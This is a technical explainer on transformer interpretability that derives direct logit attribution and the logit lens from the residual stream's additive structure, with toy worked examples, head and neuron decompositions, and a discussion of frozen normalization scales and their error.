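# Decomposing a transformer's output into head and feedforward contributions, and reading its intermediate layers with the logit lens

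## The residual stream and the two ways of reading it

A transformer language model takes in a text and gives each entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its dozens of layers pass a long list of unlabeled numbers from one to the next. Direct logit attribution and the logit lens are two simple ways to interpret those numbers in terms of words. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network's internal computation produces its output. Direct logit attribution splits a candidate word's final score into the amounts that different parts of the network added to it. The logit lens converts the unfinished state after any layer into a ranking of candidate words. Both methods work because the parts of a transformer add their results into one running vector, the residual stream, which a single matrix turns into scores at the end.

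### One token position from embedding to prediction

Text enters the model as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that teaches interpretability methods to non-experts. One of its prompts is "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a capable model continues with "Rome". A decoder-only transformer, the type behind current chat models, predicts the next token at every position of this prompt, using only that position and earlier ones. The prediction "Rome" comes from the last position, at the token "of".

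The model first converts the token "of" to a vector by looking up its row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of learned numbers per vocabulary entry. The result is x_0, the residual stream at this position before any layer has acted. In the largest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers did much of the early work, the vocabulary has 50,257 entries and each vector has 1,600 numbers. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the position in the text. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), notes that newer models typically leave position out of x_0 and supply it inside the attention computation.

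At this stage the vector at "of" holds nothing about the Colosseum. That information can arrive only through attention heads, the units that carry information between positions. Each layer has a set of them working in parallel. A head compares a query vector, computed from the current position, with key vectors from this and every earlier position, and turns the comparisons into weights. It then adds up value vectors from those positions according to the weights, and a last matrix, W_O, expands the result to the full width of the residual stream. With α_j for the weight on position j and v_j for its value vector, the output of head h in layer l at position t is

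a_(l,h) = W_O (α_1 v_1 + α_2 v_2 + … + α_t v_t)

Textbooks usually describe attention as joining the results of all heads end to end and multiplying once by a large output matrix. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the products gives the same answer, so it makes sense to speak of a single head's contribution.

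Next, the feedforward layer processes each position separately. One matrix expands the vector, a simple nonlinear function acts on each number in it, and a second matrix returns it to its original width, giving the output m_l. In the original transformer, the vector went from 512 numbers to 2,048 and back (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Many recent models replace the single feedforward layer with a mixture of experts, in which a small router picks a few of many networks for each token, and the weighted sum of their outputs takes the place of m_l.

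One full layer therefore changes the vector at a position as follows, where H is the number of heads:

x_l = x_(l-1) + (a_(l,1) + a_(l,2) + … + a_(l,H)) + m_l

The term x_(l-1) is the previous layer's output vector, which is added unchanged. The bracket contains the heads' contributions, which draw mostly on other positions. The last term is the feedforward layer's output, computed from this position's own vector after the heads' contributions have been added. Some models, including the Pythia family, compute the heads and the feedforward layer in parallel from the same x_(l-1). This changes the values, but the update is still the sum of these three terms.

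The formula leaves out normalization. Before the heads and again before the feedforward layer, the model makes a copy of the vector, rescaled to a standard size, and the component uses that copy as its input. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026), a study of a small GPT-2, notes that the model doesn't rescale the stream itself between layers, so whatever a layer adds stays in the sum at its original size.

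The larger model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has a residual stream of 2,880 numbers and 36 layers with 64 heads each. Its final state at every position is the sum of 2,341 vectors, which come from 2,304 heads, 36 feedforward layers and the embedding.

After the last layer, L, the model applies one more normalization, the final normalization, and then multiplies by the unembedding matrix W_U. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token. The product of a token's row with the normalized vector is a single number, the token's logit, and it is larger the more closely the vector lines up with that row. For gpt-oss-120b the multiplication yields 201,088 logits at each position. Softmax then turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

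probability of token i = exp(logit_i) / (sum of exp(logit_j) over all tokens j)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 percent. Softmax preserves the order of the tokens, so the logits already determine the ranking. Apart from the final normalization, the logits are the result of a sum followed by a matrix multiplication.

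### Reading, writing and the shared space

In what are now standard terms, a component "reads from" the residual stream when it multiplies the normalized vector by its input matrices, and "writes to" the stream when the model adds its output to the vector. Reading leaves the vector unchanged. Writing cannot replace what is already there, as it can in a computer's memory, so a component can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in certain feedforward units, whose output weights point almost exactly opposite to their input weights. They called the stream a communication channel because it computes nothing itself.

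Many components share the residual stream's limited dimensions. A single head in gpt-oss-120b works internally with 64 numbers, so its output always lies in a 64-dimensional subspace of the 2,880-dimensional stream, and two heads can easily write to subspaces that barely overlap. Feedforward layers are much larger, and Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, the feedforward units in the preceding layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. They also found that the embedding and unembedding matrices interact mostly with a small fraction of those dimensions, so much of what the stream carries may be information passed between layers that hardly registers in the logits.

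All layers share one vector space, partly because vectors must have the same length to be added, but more importantly because each update adds to x_(l-1) without first multiplying it by a matrix. A direction that a head in layer 3 writes along is therefore still the same direction in layer 30 and at the unembedding matrix, W_U. This means W_U can be applied directly to the output of any component or to the state after any layer.

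The result may not make sense, as the blogger nostalgebraist noted when introducing the logit lens. The post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) imagines a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotates its vectors at every layer. The intermediate states would keep all their information, but the output matrix would turn them into gibberish. The post gives two reasons why training tends not to produce such a model. In a residual design, a layer can leave the vector unchanged by adding nothing to it, but must compute an update to rotate it. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favors many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons make such a model unlikely, but they don't guarantee that a given layer of a given model will be readable.

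The individual numbers in the residual stream have no meaning of their own, because rotating the stream together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Directions in the stream have meaning, but only relative to the matrices that read them. W_U is useful for interpreting the stream because its outputs, unlike those of the other matrices, correspond to tokens that people can read.

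### The two procedures

Direct logit attribution measures how much each part of the network directly raised or lowered a token's logit. It takes the vector that one component added at the position of interest, such as the output of one head in layer 21 at the token "of", scales it as the final normalization scaled the full vector in the actual run, and multiplies it by W_U. The entry for "Rome" in the result is that head's direct contribution to the logit of "Rome", excluding the effects of anything later components did with its output.

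The logit lens applies the final normalization and W_U to the running total x_l after some layer, as though that layer were the last, to get logits or probabilities. The result is what the model would output if every later layer added nothing. Lincroft and colleagues describe this to lay users as what the model would choose if it had to commit at that layer.

Both methods apply the same matrix to different inputs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison, describing the lens as the aggregate view and direct logit attribution as the way to isolate one layer or head. The two methods complement each other. If the lens ranks "Rome" fortieth after layer 20 and first after layer 21, the jump shows that something in layer 21 mattered but doesn't identify the component responsible. Applying direct logit attribution to that layer's heads and its feedforward layer shows which of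 them wrote in the direction of "Rome".

The logit lens is the older of the two as a named method. nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-2 and reported that the middle layers often yield sensible guesses, which later layers refine into the final prediction. The author chose the word "lens" because the method shows only part of what is in the vector. In 2021, nostalgebraist added a notebook that extended the approach to the separate contributions of attention and feedforward blocks.

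At the end of that year, Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, described the stream as a sum. They studied toy models with at most two layers and no feedforward layers, and noted that many of their mathematical observations were not new. Their simplest model has no layers. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits are W_U W_E applied to the token, where W_E is the embedding matrix. The best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. In every deeper model, the same product gives the embedding's direct contribution to the logits, which helps, for instance, to make "Obama" likely after "Barack". Calculating this contribution is direct logit attribution for one component, and it requires only the weights.

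### Uses in 2026

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the logit lens first among the methods for decoding intermediate states. They say its main use is to follow a prediction through the layers and find where the eventual output token starts to rank high. Zhang and colleagues group the lens with the projection of single components under the name "vocabulary projection", and list its applications to heads, individual feedforward units and features extracted by other interpretability tools. In the best-known result on heads, the model must supply one of two names in a sentence, and some heads write in the direction of the correct name while others write against it.

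Zhang and colleagues favor the logit lens because it needs no extra training or labeled data, and Barez and colleagues say it gives an intuitive view of how a prediction develops across the layers. Both surveys class the evidence as correlational. This matters for one of the most-cited findings, that English words tend to appear in the middle-layer readouts when multilingual models work in other languages. Zhang and colleagues write that this confirms English as an internal pivot for reasoning. *MicroLens* (2026), which presents a viewer for the residual stream, says only that researchers have used lens readouts to argue this, and also to argue that models work out the intermediate step of two-step questions internally. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because a high score for an English token shows that the vector lines up with that token's row in W_U, which could happen without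 later layers using that alignment.

Much recent work applies the logit lens to AI agents. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines an agent that operates websites and sometimes names page elements that do not exist. In the failed runs, the readouts at layers 21 to 27 settled on generic labels such as "Search" or "Enter", which are plausible on a website but were absent from the page. In the successful runs, they settled on the right tokens for the page. The readouts show where in the network the wrong label appears, but not what caused it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studies agents that give in to a majority. It reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, where the agent's answer begins, and checks how high the names from the agent's original premise still rank. It concludes that the agents still represent the premise after yielding,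 which their written answers alone could not have revealed.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) wrote the logit as an exact sum over pieces much smaller than heads and layers: single feedforward units and single channels of attention heads. In a twelve-layer model built like the smallest GPT-2, 53 of these pieces account for ninety percent of a prediction. Oskin got this figure by measuring each contribution against the net total, after positive and negative contributions have largely canceled. When contributions are instead measured against the sum of their absolute sizes, as is more usual, a single prediction in the study's 18 models depends on anywhere from three thousand to two hundred thousand pieces.

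## Splitting the final residual stream and moving the unembedding inside the sum

Sums like Oskin's rest on two steps of algebra. The first writes the final residual stream as a sum of vectors. The second multiplies each vector by W_U separately and adds the results, which gives the same logits as multiplying the total by W_U. The formulas below leave out the final normalization.

### From layer updates to one sum

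Layer 1 adds its heads' outputs and its feedforward output to the embedding:

x_1 = x_0 + (a_(1,1) + … + a_(1,H)) + m_1

Layer 2 does the same to x_1. Replacing x_1 with the right-hand side above gives

x_2 = x_0 + (a_(1,1) + … + a_(1,H)) + m_1 + (a_(2,1) + … + a_(2,H)) + m_2

and continuing to the last layer, L, gives

x_L = x_0 + (sum of a_(l,h) over all layers and heads) + (sum of m_l over all layers)

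The substitution relies only on the model adding each component's output to the stream, however the component computed it. The result therefore holds for every prompt and for both trained and untrained models. It also holds at each position separately. In "The Colosseum is in the city of", the final state at "of" is the sum of the vectors that components added at "of".

Listing heads as separate terms relies on the equivalence that Elhage and colleagues pointed out between one large output matrix, W_O, and a separate block for each head. It follows from how matrix multiplication works. Let r_h be the short vector that head h returns before W_O is applied. In gpt-oss-120b, joining these vectors end to end gives 4,096 numbers, 64 from each head, so W_O has 4,096 columns. Multiplying a matrix by a vector means taking each column times the matching number in the vector and adding up the results.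 The first 64 columns therefore meet only the numbers from head 1, the next 64 only those from head 2, and so on. Cutting W_O into one block of columns per head gives

W_O (r_1, …, r_H joined) = W_(O,1) r_1 + … + W_(O,H) r_H

and the term for head h is a_(l,h). Suppose a layer has two heads that return a single number each, 2 and 1, and that the columns of W_O are (-0.5, 2) and (1, 0). The full multiplication gives (0, 4). Head by head, 2 times (-0.5, 2) is (-1, 4) and 1 times (1, 0) is (1, 0), which also add up to (0, 4). The split still works in models whose heads share keys and values, such as Qwen3-4B, which has 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values. Each head there keeps its own attention weights and its own block of W_O.

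Many models also add biases, which are learned and stay the same for every input. A bias added after W_O belongs to the attention layer as a whole, since no head's block produces it. Value vectors can also include a bias, which the head's weighted average leaves unchanged wherever the head attends, because the attention weights sum to one. The bias on a feedforward layer's second matrix adds a fixed vector to the stream. The bias on its first matrix enters before the nonlinear function, so its effect is mixed into the layer's activations and has no separate term. A bias on the unembedding adds a fixed amount to each token's logit.

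The fixed biases can go into a separate term. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, did this for BERT, an older model that normalizes after every addition. Their bias term, which also includes the averages that normalization subtracts, made up as much as 23 percent of the final vector. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, drop the biases, reasoning that constants carry no information about the input. *DecompX* (2023) objects to leaving them out because the parts then no longer add up to the model's logits. Dropping them seems harmless when explaining why a model treats two prompts differently, but it is a mistake when explaining a single prediction, because a constant can favor one token over another on every prompt. Many newer models avoid the issue. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based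 Language Models*, note that Llama, PaLM and OLMo leave biases out.

### Multiplying each part by the unembedding matrix

Matrix multiplication distributes over addition: W_U (p + q) equals W_U p + W_U q for any two vectors p and q. Applied to the sum for x_L, this gives

W_U x_L = W_U x_0 + (sum of W_U a_(l,h)) + (sum of W_U m_l)

Each product on the right is a list with one number per vocabulary token. A component's contribution to one token is the dot product of that token's row of W_U with the component's output.

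A model small enough to work by hand has three tokens in its vocabulary and two numbers in its residual stream. The rows of W_U are (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "Rome" and (1.5, 1.5) for "the". Layer 1 has two heads, 1.1 and 1.2, whose outputs are those of the W_O example. Layer 2 has one head, 2.1, and each layer has a feedforward layer. Head 1.1 outputs (-1, 4), so it contributes 0 × (-1) + 2 × 4 = 8 to "Rome" and 1.5 × (-1) + 1.5 × 4 = 4.5 to "the". The same calculation for every component and token gives the full table:

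| Component | Output | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Head 1.1 | (-1, 4) | -2 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Head 1.2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Feedforward 1 | (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Head 2.1 | (4, -2) | 8 | -4 | 3 |
| Feedforward 2 | (2, -4) | 4 | -8 | -3 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 14 | 2 | 12 |

Adding the outputs first gives (7, 1), and multiplying that by W_U gives 14, 2 and 12, the same as the column totals in the bottom row. "Paris" has the highest logit, mostly because of head 2.1. Head 1.1 adds 8 to "Rome" and feedforward 2 subtracts 8, so its total is low despite these large contributions. "The" is a close second, although no component favors it strongly. Its row of W_U points halfway between the rows for the two cities, so almost anything that raises either city's logit also raises its own.

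Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models nearly this small, with eight tokens, eight numbers in the stream and no normalization, so the sum above is exact for them. Their task was to name whichever of two people a short sequence had mentioned only once. A model with one layer and one head gave each name a probability of about one half. With two heads, the model was always right, and splitting its output by head shows how. One head's output pointed mainly along the sum of the two names' directions, raising both names' logits. The other's pointed mainly along their difference, raising the correct name's logit and lowering the wrong one's, so the two contributions to the wrong name roughly canceled.

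In a large model, comparing the column totals with the model's actual logits is a good test of the code, because a forgotten bias or a head counted twice would make them differ. The parts in *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which include an unembedding bias, add up to within 0.0001 of the model's logits. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies models that learn from examples in the prompt to label sentences with made-up words. It splits the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect labels into parts, whose sum differs from the model's actual value by an average of 0.045 in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3. The models ran in a 16-bit number format, and rounding probably accounts for much of the error. An error of that size matters little for a contribution of 2, but it is larger than a contribution of 0.02.

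### The direct path from embedding to logits

The term W_U x_0 is the embedding's direct contribution, also called the direct path. It comes from the fixed table W_U W_E, which for GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion entries, one for each pair of a current token and a possible next token. Models that add a position vector to x_0, as GPT-2 does, have a second table, with one entry for each pair of a position and a possible next token.

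The first table depends only on the current token, so the token embedding makes the same contribution at the end of "The Colosseum is in the city of" as at the end of "She drank a cup of". This contribution may help little with prediction. In Adhikari's task, every sequence ends with the same marker token, so a model with no layers gave each of the six names in its vocabulary the same probability, about 17 percent.

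In a full-sized model, other components can also learn which tokens follow which, so the direct path alone no longer matches those statistics. Elhage and colleagues describe it as filling in what the rest of the model leaves out, such as word pairs that no general rule of grammar predicts. The first feedforward layer is well suited to take over much of the prediction from the current token, since it also processes that token's vector and can apply a nonlinear function to it. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) supports this: it looked for small subsets of a model's parameters that predict the next token from the current one alone, and found them concentrated in the first feedforward layer. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, feedforward layers held 82 percent of these parameters. A weak direct contribution for "Obama" after "Barack" therefore isn't evidence that the model has failed to learn the pair.

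Some models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The table entry for a token followed by itself is then the dot product of that token's vector with itself, which is usually large. Text rarely repeats a token immediately, so later components must cancel this contribution. *Logit Prisms* (Nguyễn, 2024) reports a pattern that fits this in Google's gemma-2b, where the first attention layer follows a strong positive contribution from the embedding with an equally strong negative one. The paper offers the shared matrix only as a possible explanation. In models that share the matrix, though, a large contribution from the embedding may come from the design and tell us nothing about the prompt.

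### Splitting a head by source token

A head's output is itself a weighted sum of value vectors. Moving the head's block of W_O inside that sum gives

a_(l,h) = α_1 W_(O,h) v_1 + α_2 W_(O,h) v_2 + … + α_t W_(O,h) v_t

with α_j and v_j, as before, the attention weight and value vector for position j. Multiplying each term by W_U gives the contribution that came from each source position through this head. Suppose that head 2.1 in the toy model puts a weight of 0.75 on one token and 0.25 on another, and that their value vectors, after multiplication by W_O, are (5, -3) and (1, 1). The weighted vectors add up to (4, -2), as the table requires. Of the head's contribution of 8 to "Paris", 7.5 came from one token and 0.5 from the other.

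From the attention weights alone, we would have estimated a split of three to one. Such estimates can be much further off, because heads often put most of their weight on a default token when no other token is relevant. Elhage and colleagues observed that value vectors at these default tokens tend to be small, so a head may attend heavily to one and contribute almost nothing.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used the split by source token to study how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts like "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads drew their contribution almost entirely from the subject, "The Colosseum", and raised the logits of facts about it. Others drew it from the relation, "is in the country of", and raised the logits of many countries whatever the subject was. A third group, which they call mixed heads, did both. A mixed head raised the correct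 country more than others from the subject's tokens, and raised countries in general from the relation's tokens. The head's total would have merged these two contributions into one number. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also computes a separate contribution for every combination of layer, head and source position.

The vector at a source position can carry information from other words, so a contribution credited to that position may not come from the word there. By the middle of a network, the vector at "of" may hold information about the Colosseum, and when a head reads that information, its contribution is credited to "of". Chughtai and colleagues consider their labels mostly safe for short prompts but possibly misleading for long ones. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, try to correct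 for this by estimating what share of each vector came from each input word. In their example, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to a logit. The word "upon" accounts for half of the vector at the first position and a quarter at the second, so it gets credit for 5 + 1 = 6. They tested whether the resulting scores picked out the words that grammar makes decisive, such as "report" in "A report about the Impressionists has". The correction helped most when the decisive word was far from the prediction, and otherwise made little difference. Because the shares are estimates, the corrected split is no longer exact.

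### Splitting a feedforward layer by neuron

A feedforward layer splits in much the same way. Its first matrix and nonlinear function produce a list of activations, one for each neuron. Its second matrix holds one output vector per neuron, and the layer's output is

m_l = n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + … + n_K w_K

plus any bias, where n_k is the activation of neuron k and w_k is its output vector. In a mixture of experts, the router's weight multiplies each activation as well. Suppose feedforward 2 in the toy model has two active neurons, one with activation 2 and output vector (2, -1), and one with activation 1 and output vector (-2, -2). Together they give (2, -4). The layer's contribution of 4 to "Paris" turns out to be 8 from one neuron and -4 from the other.

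Since w_k and W_U are both fixed weights, their product can be computed in advance, and it shows which tokens the neuron raises and lowers. The input determines only the strength and sign with which the neuron applies this pattern. According to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), only a few neurons have high activations on any one token. In a model with 10 layers of 3,000 neurons, most of the 30,000 terms would therefore be small.

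Nguyễn traced one prediction to this level. Given "7+2=", gemma-2b correctly answers "9", and the feedforward layer at layer 16 favored "9" over the other digits far more than any other layer did. Most of its 16,384 neurons were inactive. Among the strongest, one separated odd digits from even ones, another raised "7" and a third lowered it. None of them clearly favored "9" alone, but the sum of their contributions was highest for "9".

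Chen and colleagues point out that the two splits have the same form, a weighted sum of vectors, with attention weights in one case and activations in the other. The attention split can be taken further because a head computes its value vectors from the residual stream by a matrix multiplication. With the attention weights and the normalization inside the model held fixed, each value vector splits again into contributions from earlier components. Nguyễn did this for "The capital city of France is". The contribution to "Paris" came mainly from attention layer 15, within it from head 6, and within that from the token "France". Splitting the vector at "France" again showed that the token's original embedding contributed most, so the model had apparently stored the link to Paris there.

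A neuron's activation function is nonlinear, so its output for a sum of inputs isn't the sum of its outputs for each input. Mickus and colleagues checked whether BERT's feedforward layers are nearly linear in practice, which would have made this a minor problem. The best linear approximation left 30 to 60 percent of the variation in their outputs unexplained, depending on the layer. Continuing the decomposition past a feedforward layer therefore requires a further assumption, such as holding the activations fixed.

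### How fine a split to use

Splitting gpt-oss-120b by layer gives 73 numbers per token: 36 for attention, 36 for feedforward layers and one for the embedding. Splitting attention by head raises the total to the 2,341 terms counted earlier. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, splitting the heads by source position as well gives more than two million. It makes sense to start with layers and split further only where a total stands out or there is reason to suspect that its parts cancel.

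Splitting attention's contribution by head shows whether it is concentrated or spread out. In Gao and Gao's work on Qwen3-4B, attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed 0.66 to an average gap of 0.68 between the correct and incorrect labels. No head in the model contributed more than 0.2, so the 0.66 came from several heads. When they changed the prompt so that the other label became correct, it took 14 heads to account for half of the change in direct contributions and 46 to account for 80 percent.

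Splitting by source position produces more numbers, but it is useful when the question is which part of the prompt a head used, as with the mixed heads. Splitting by neuron is useful when one feedforward layer dominates, as in Nguyễn's addition example. If neither gives readable parts, one can leave the component's output whole and split the direction that measures its contribution. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) takes the direction in which W_U favors one token over another and breaks it into learned features, each associated with a recognizable topic. For a prompt ending in "The appropriate next action is to", the final layer's total contribution was only 0.7, which would make the layer look unimportant. Features related to verifying and checking contributed 3.5, but other features, including those for "assume" and similar verbs, offset most of that. The results depend on how well the method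 learned the features, which also leave a small remainder unexplained.

### What the exact sum leaves out

Later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones. In the toy model, head 2.1 computed its output from a stream that already contained the embedding and everything layer 1 had added. Feedforward 2 used that same stream plus the output of head 2.1. The table records what each component added in one run, so it can't be used to predict what the model would do if a component were missing.

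Head 1.1 contributes 8 to the logit of "Rome". Subtracting its row from the table would lower that logit from 2 to -6. But if the neurons in feedforward 2 respond only when the stream points strongly toward "Rome", they might stay inactive without head 1.1, and their contribution of -8 would disappear too. If nothing else changed, removing the head would leave the logit at 2, even though the head's direct contribution of 8 is correct.

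The sum also attributes the output to whichever component wrote to the logits last. In Qwen3-4B, heads in layers 21 to 29 find the examples that match the new sentence and copy their labels to the position where the answer will appear. Gao and Gao regard these heads as the source of the answer, but attention in those layers contributes only 0.14 directly. Much of the heads' influence passes through later components that read the copied labels.

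Some components contribute heavily whatever the prompt is about, so a single prompt doesn't reveal which contributions are specific to the task. Chen and colleagues traced credit from the logits back through GPT-2 small on prompts that require choosing between two names, and again on similar prompts in which no name repeats, which removes the task. Components known from earlier experiments to matter for the task lost much of their credit on the second set, while those in the first layer kept theirs, behaving much like a bias.

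The fact that the parts add up doesn't support any particular account of what they do. Head 2.1's output of (4, -2) could also be written as (100, 0) plus (-96, -2), and the columns would still total 14, 2 and 12. Splitting by heads and neurons is more meaningful than an arbitrary split because the model computes those vectors separately, but testing whether a given head matters to the answer requires intervening on the model.

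## Handling the final normalization and choosing which logits to compare

The sums so far leave out the final normalization, which rescales the residual stream just before W_U. The amount of rescaling depends on all the components together, so the table has no separate row for it. The choice of which logits to compare also matters, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A component can therefore raise a token's logit without making that token more likely.

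### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm. For a vector x whose numbers have the average μ, it computes

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x - μ) / σ + b

σ = square root of (average of (x_i - μ)² + ε)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying number by number, g and b are learned vectors called the gain and the bias, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Most newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average and usually has no bias:

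RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / r

r = square root of (average of x_i² + ε)

The divisor r is the root mean square, or RMS. In both formulas, the division is the only step that isn't linear.

Subtracting the average, or centering, is linear, so centering each component's output and adding the results gives the same vector as centering the total. Elhage and colleagues point out that centering removes one fixed direction, the one in which all the numbers are equal. A model like GPT-2 centers the stream every time a component reads it, so no component ever uses that direction, and we can remove it in advance from every matrix that writes to the stream. Guo, Yue and colleagues prove in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) that RMSNorm can then replace LayerNorm without changing the model's output. They did this to make models run 2 to 12 percent faster. For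 the decomposition, we can therefore treat a LayerNorm model with centered weights like an RMSNorm model.

The gain can move into the unembedding matrix. Multiplying the first number of x by the first gain and then by the first column of W_U is the same as multiplying that column by the gain beforehand. With a gain of (2, 0.5), the toy model's row for "the" would change from (1.5, 1.5) to (3, 0.75). The bias becomes W_U b, a fixed amount per token that joins the other constants. Researchers call this folding. With W' for the folded matrix and s for the divisor, the logits are

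logits = W' x_L / s + constants

Folding the gain into W_U leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but it matters for attribution. If a component's output is multiplied by the original W_U without the gain, it is measured along the wrong direction for every token.

### The frozen scale

The divisor can't be folded, because it depends on the whole stream. Doubling x_L doubles s and leaves the logits as they were. The usual solution is to record s during the real forward pass and treat it as a constant, the frozen scale. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, used it on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. For a component with output f, the direct contribution is

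W' f / s

Each token position in each prompt has its own s. Because s is the number the model actually divided by, the contributions and constants still add up to the model's logits. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) likewise notes that treating the divisor as a constant makes LayerNorm a linear function without changing the computed result.

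Suppose the toy model uses RMSNorm with a gain of 1. Its final stream is (7, 1), so the RMS is the square root of (49 + 1) / 2, which is 5. Dividing by 5 changes the logits from 14, 2 and 12 to 2.8 for "Paris", 0.4 for "Rome" and 2.4 for "the", and the probabilities are about 57, 5 and 38 percent. "Paris" leads "Rome" by 2.4. With the scale frozen at 5, the contributions to this lead are 0 from the embedding, -2.0 from head 1.1, 0.4 from head 1.2, -0.8 from feedforward 1, and 2.4 each from head 2.1 and feedforward 2, which add up to 2.4.

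These numbers do not tell us what the lead would be if a component were absent. Take head 1.1's output out of the final stream and keep everything else. The frozen scale predicts a lead of 2.4 + 2.0 = 4.4. But the stream is now (8, -3), whose RMS is 6.04, and the model would divide by that instead. The lead is therefore 22 / 6.04 = 3.64. The head's true direct effect is 2.4 - 3.64 = -1.24, not -2.0. (The changed divisor is one reason why removing a component from a real model often matters less than expected.)

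The table gives both figures for each component, along with a third that uses the derivative, explained below.

| Component | Frozen scale | Removed, RMS recomputed | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | -0.43 | -0.38 |
| Head 1.1 | -2.0 | -1.24 | -1.86 |
| Head 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Feedforward 1 | -0.8 | -0.8 | -0.90 |
| Head 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.15 |
| Feedforward 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.92 |
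| Sum | 2.4 | 2.41 | 0 |

The first two columns differ by the lead that remains after the removal, before division, multiplied by the change in 1/s. For head 1.1 that is 22 × (1/5 - 1/6.04), or 0.76. The frozen scale is exact for feedforward 1 because removing that layer leaves (7, -1), which has the same RMS. It is also exact for head 2.1 because "Paris" and "Rome" tie without that head, and they still tie after division by any scale. The second column's total is close to 2.4 only by chance. For the logit of "Paris" alone, the removal effects add up to 1.73, although the logit is 2.8.

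The derivative measures how fast the lead changes when a small fraction of a component's output is added or taken away. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) starts from this approximation to derive its score for attention heads. The approximation works well for the embedding and head 1.2, whose removal barely moves the lead, but it gives head 2.1 less than half of its true direct effect. It also can't divide a logit among components, because scaling the whole stream doesn't change the output of RMSNorm, so the derivative contributions always add up to zero (apart from the effect of ε).

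AtP* (2024) mathematically compares the two approximations for a related task, estimating what happens when one prompt's residual stream replaces another's. Freezing the divisor reduces the error when the two vectors have the same length or point in clearly different directions, but mostly increases it when they are close together. The frozen scale is therefore a poor choice for studying small changes, but it is the only method in the table whose parts are guaranteed to add up to the output.

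Lieberum and colleagues observed that replacing one component's output in Chinchilla changed the final RMS only slightly, because the last few layers contribute most of it. They expected that treating the RMS as constant would fail if someone set components in those layers to zero. TransformerLens's developers, who maintain an open-source library for this kind of analysis, similarly write in *further comments* that the approximation is mostly safe unless the components under study make up a good fraction of the residual stream's norm.

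### How large the error is in GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error by building models without it. They took the four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the divisor in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Replacing all the divisors at once ruined the model, so they replaced one at a time, starting with those before the feedforward layers, and trained the model briefly after each replacement to let it adapt. An extra training penalty kept the stream's size similar across positions.

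Removing LayerNorm raised the loss only slightly on most text. For GPT-2 XL, the largest model, the average prediction loss on a filtered collection of text rose from 2.37 to 2.40. In the smaller models it rose by at most 0.10. On the unfiltered collection, the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, although its median loss was only slightly above the original's. The high average came from a few sequences where the model assigned extremely high probability to wrong predictions. The paper concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modeling. A later version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says only that these models can perform comparably without it, which the evidence supports better.

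Baroni and colleagues then compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. As in the toy example, they computed the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalization. In the original model, the average error was 49 percent of the average size of the true effect. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero because the two quantities are mathematically equal. In a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its LayerNorms, it was 58 percent.

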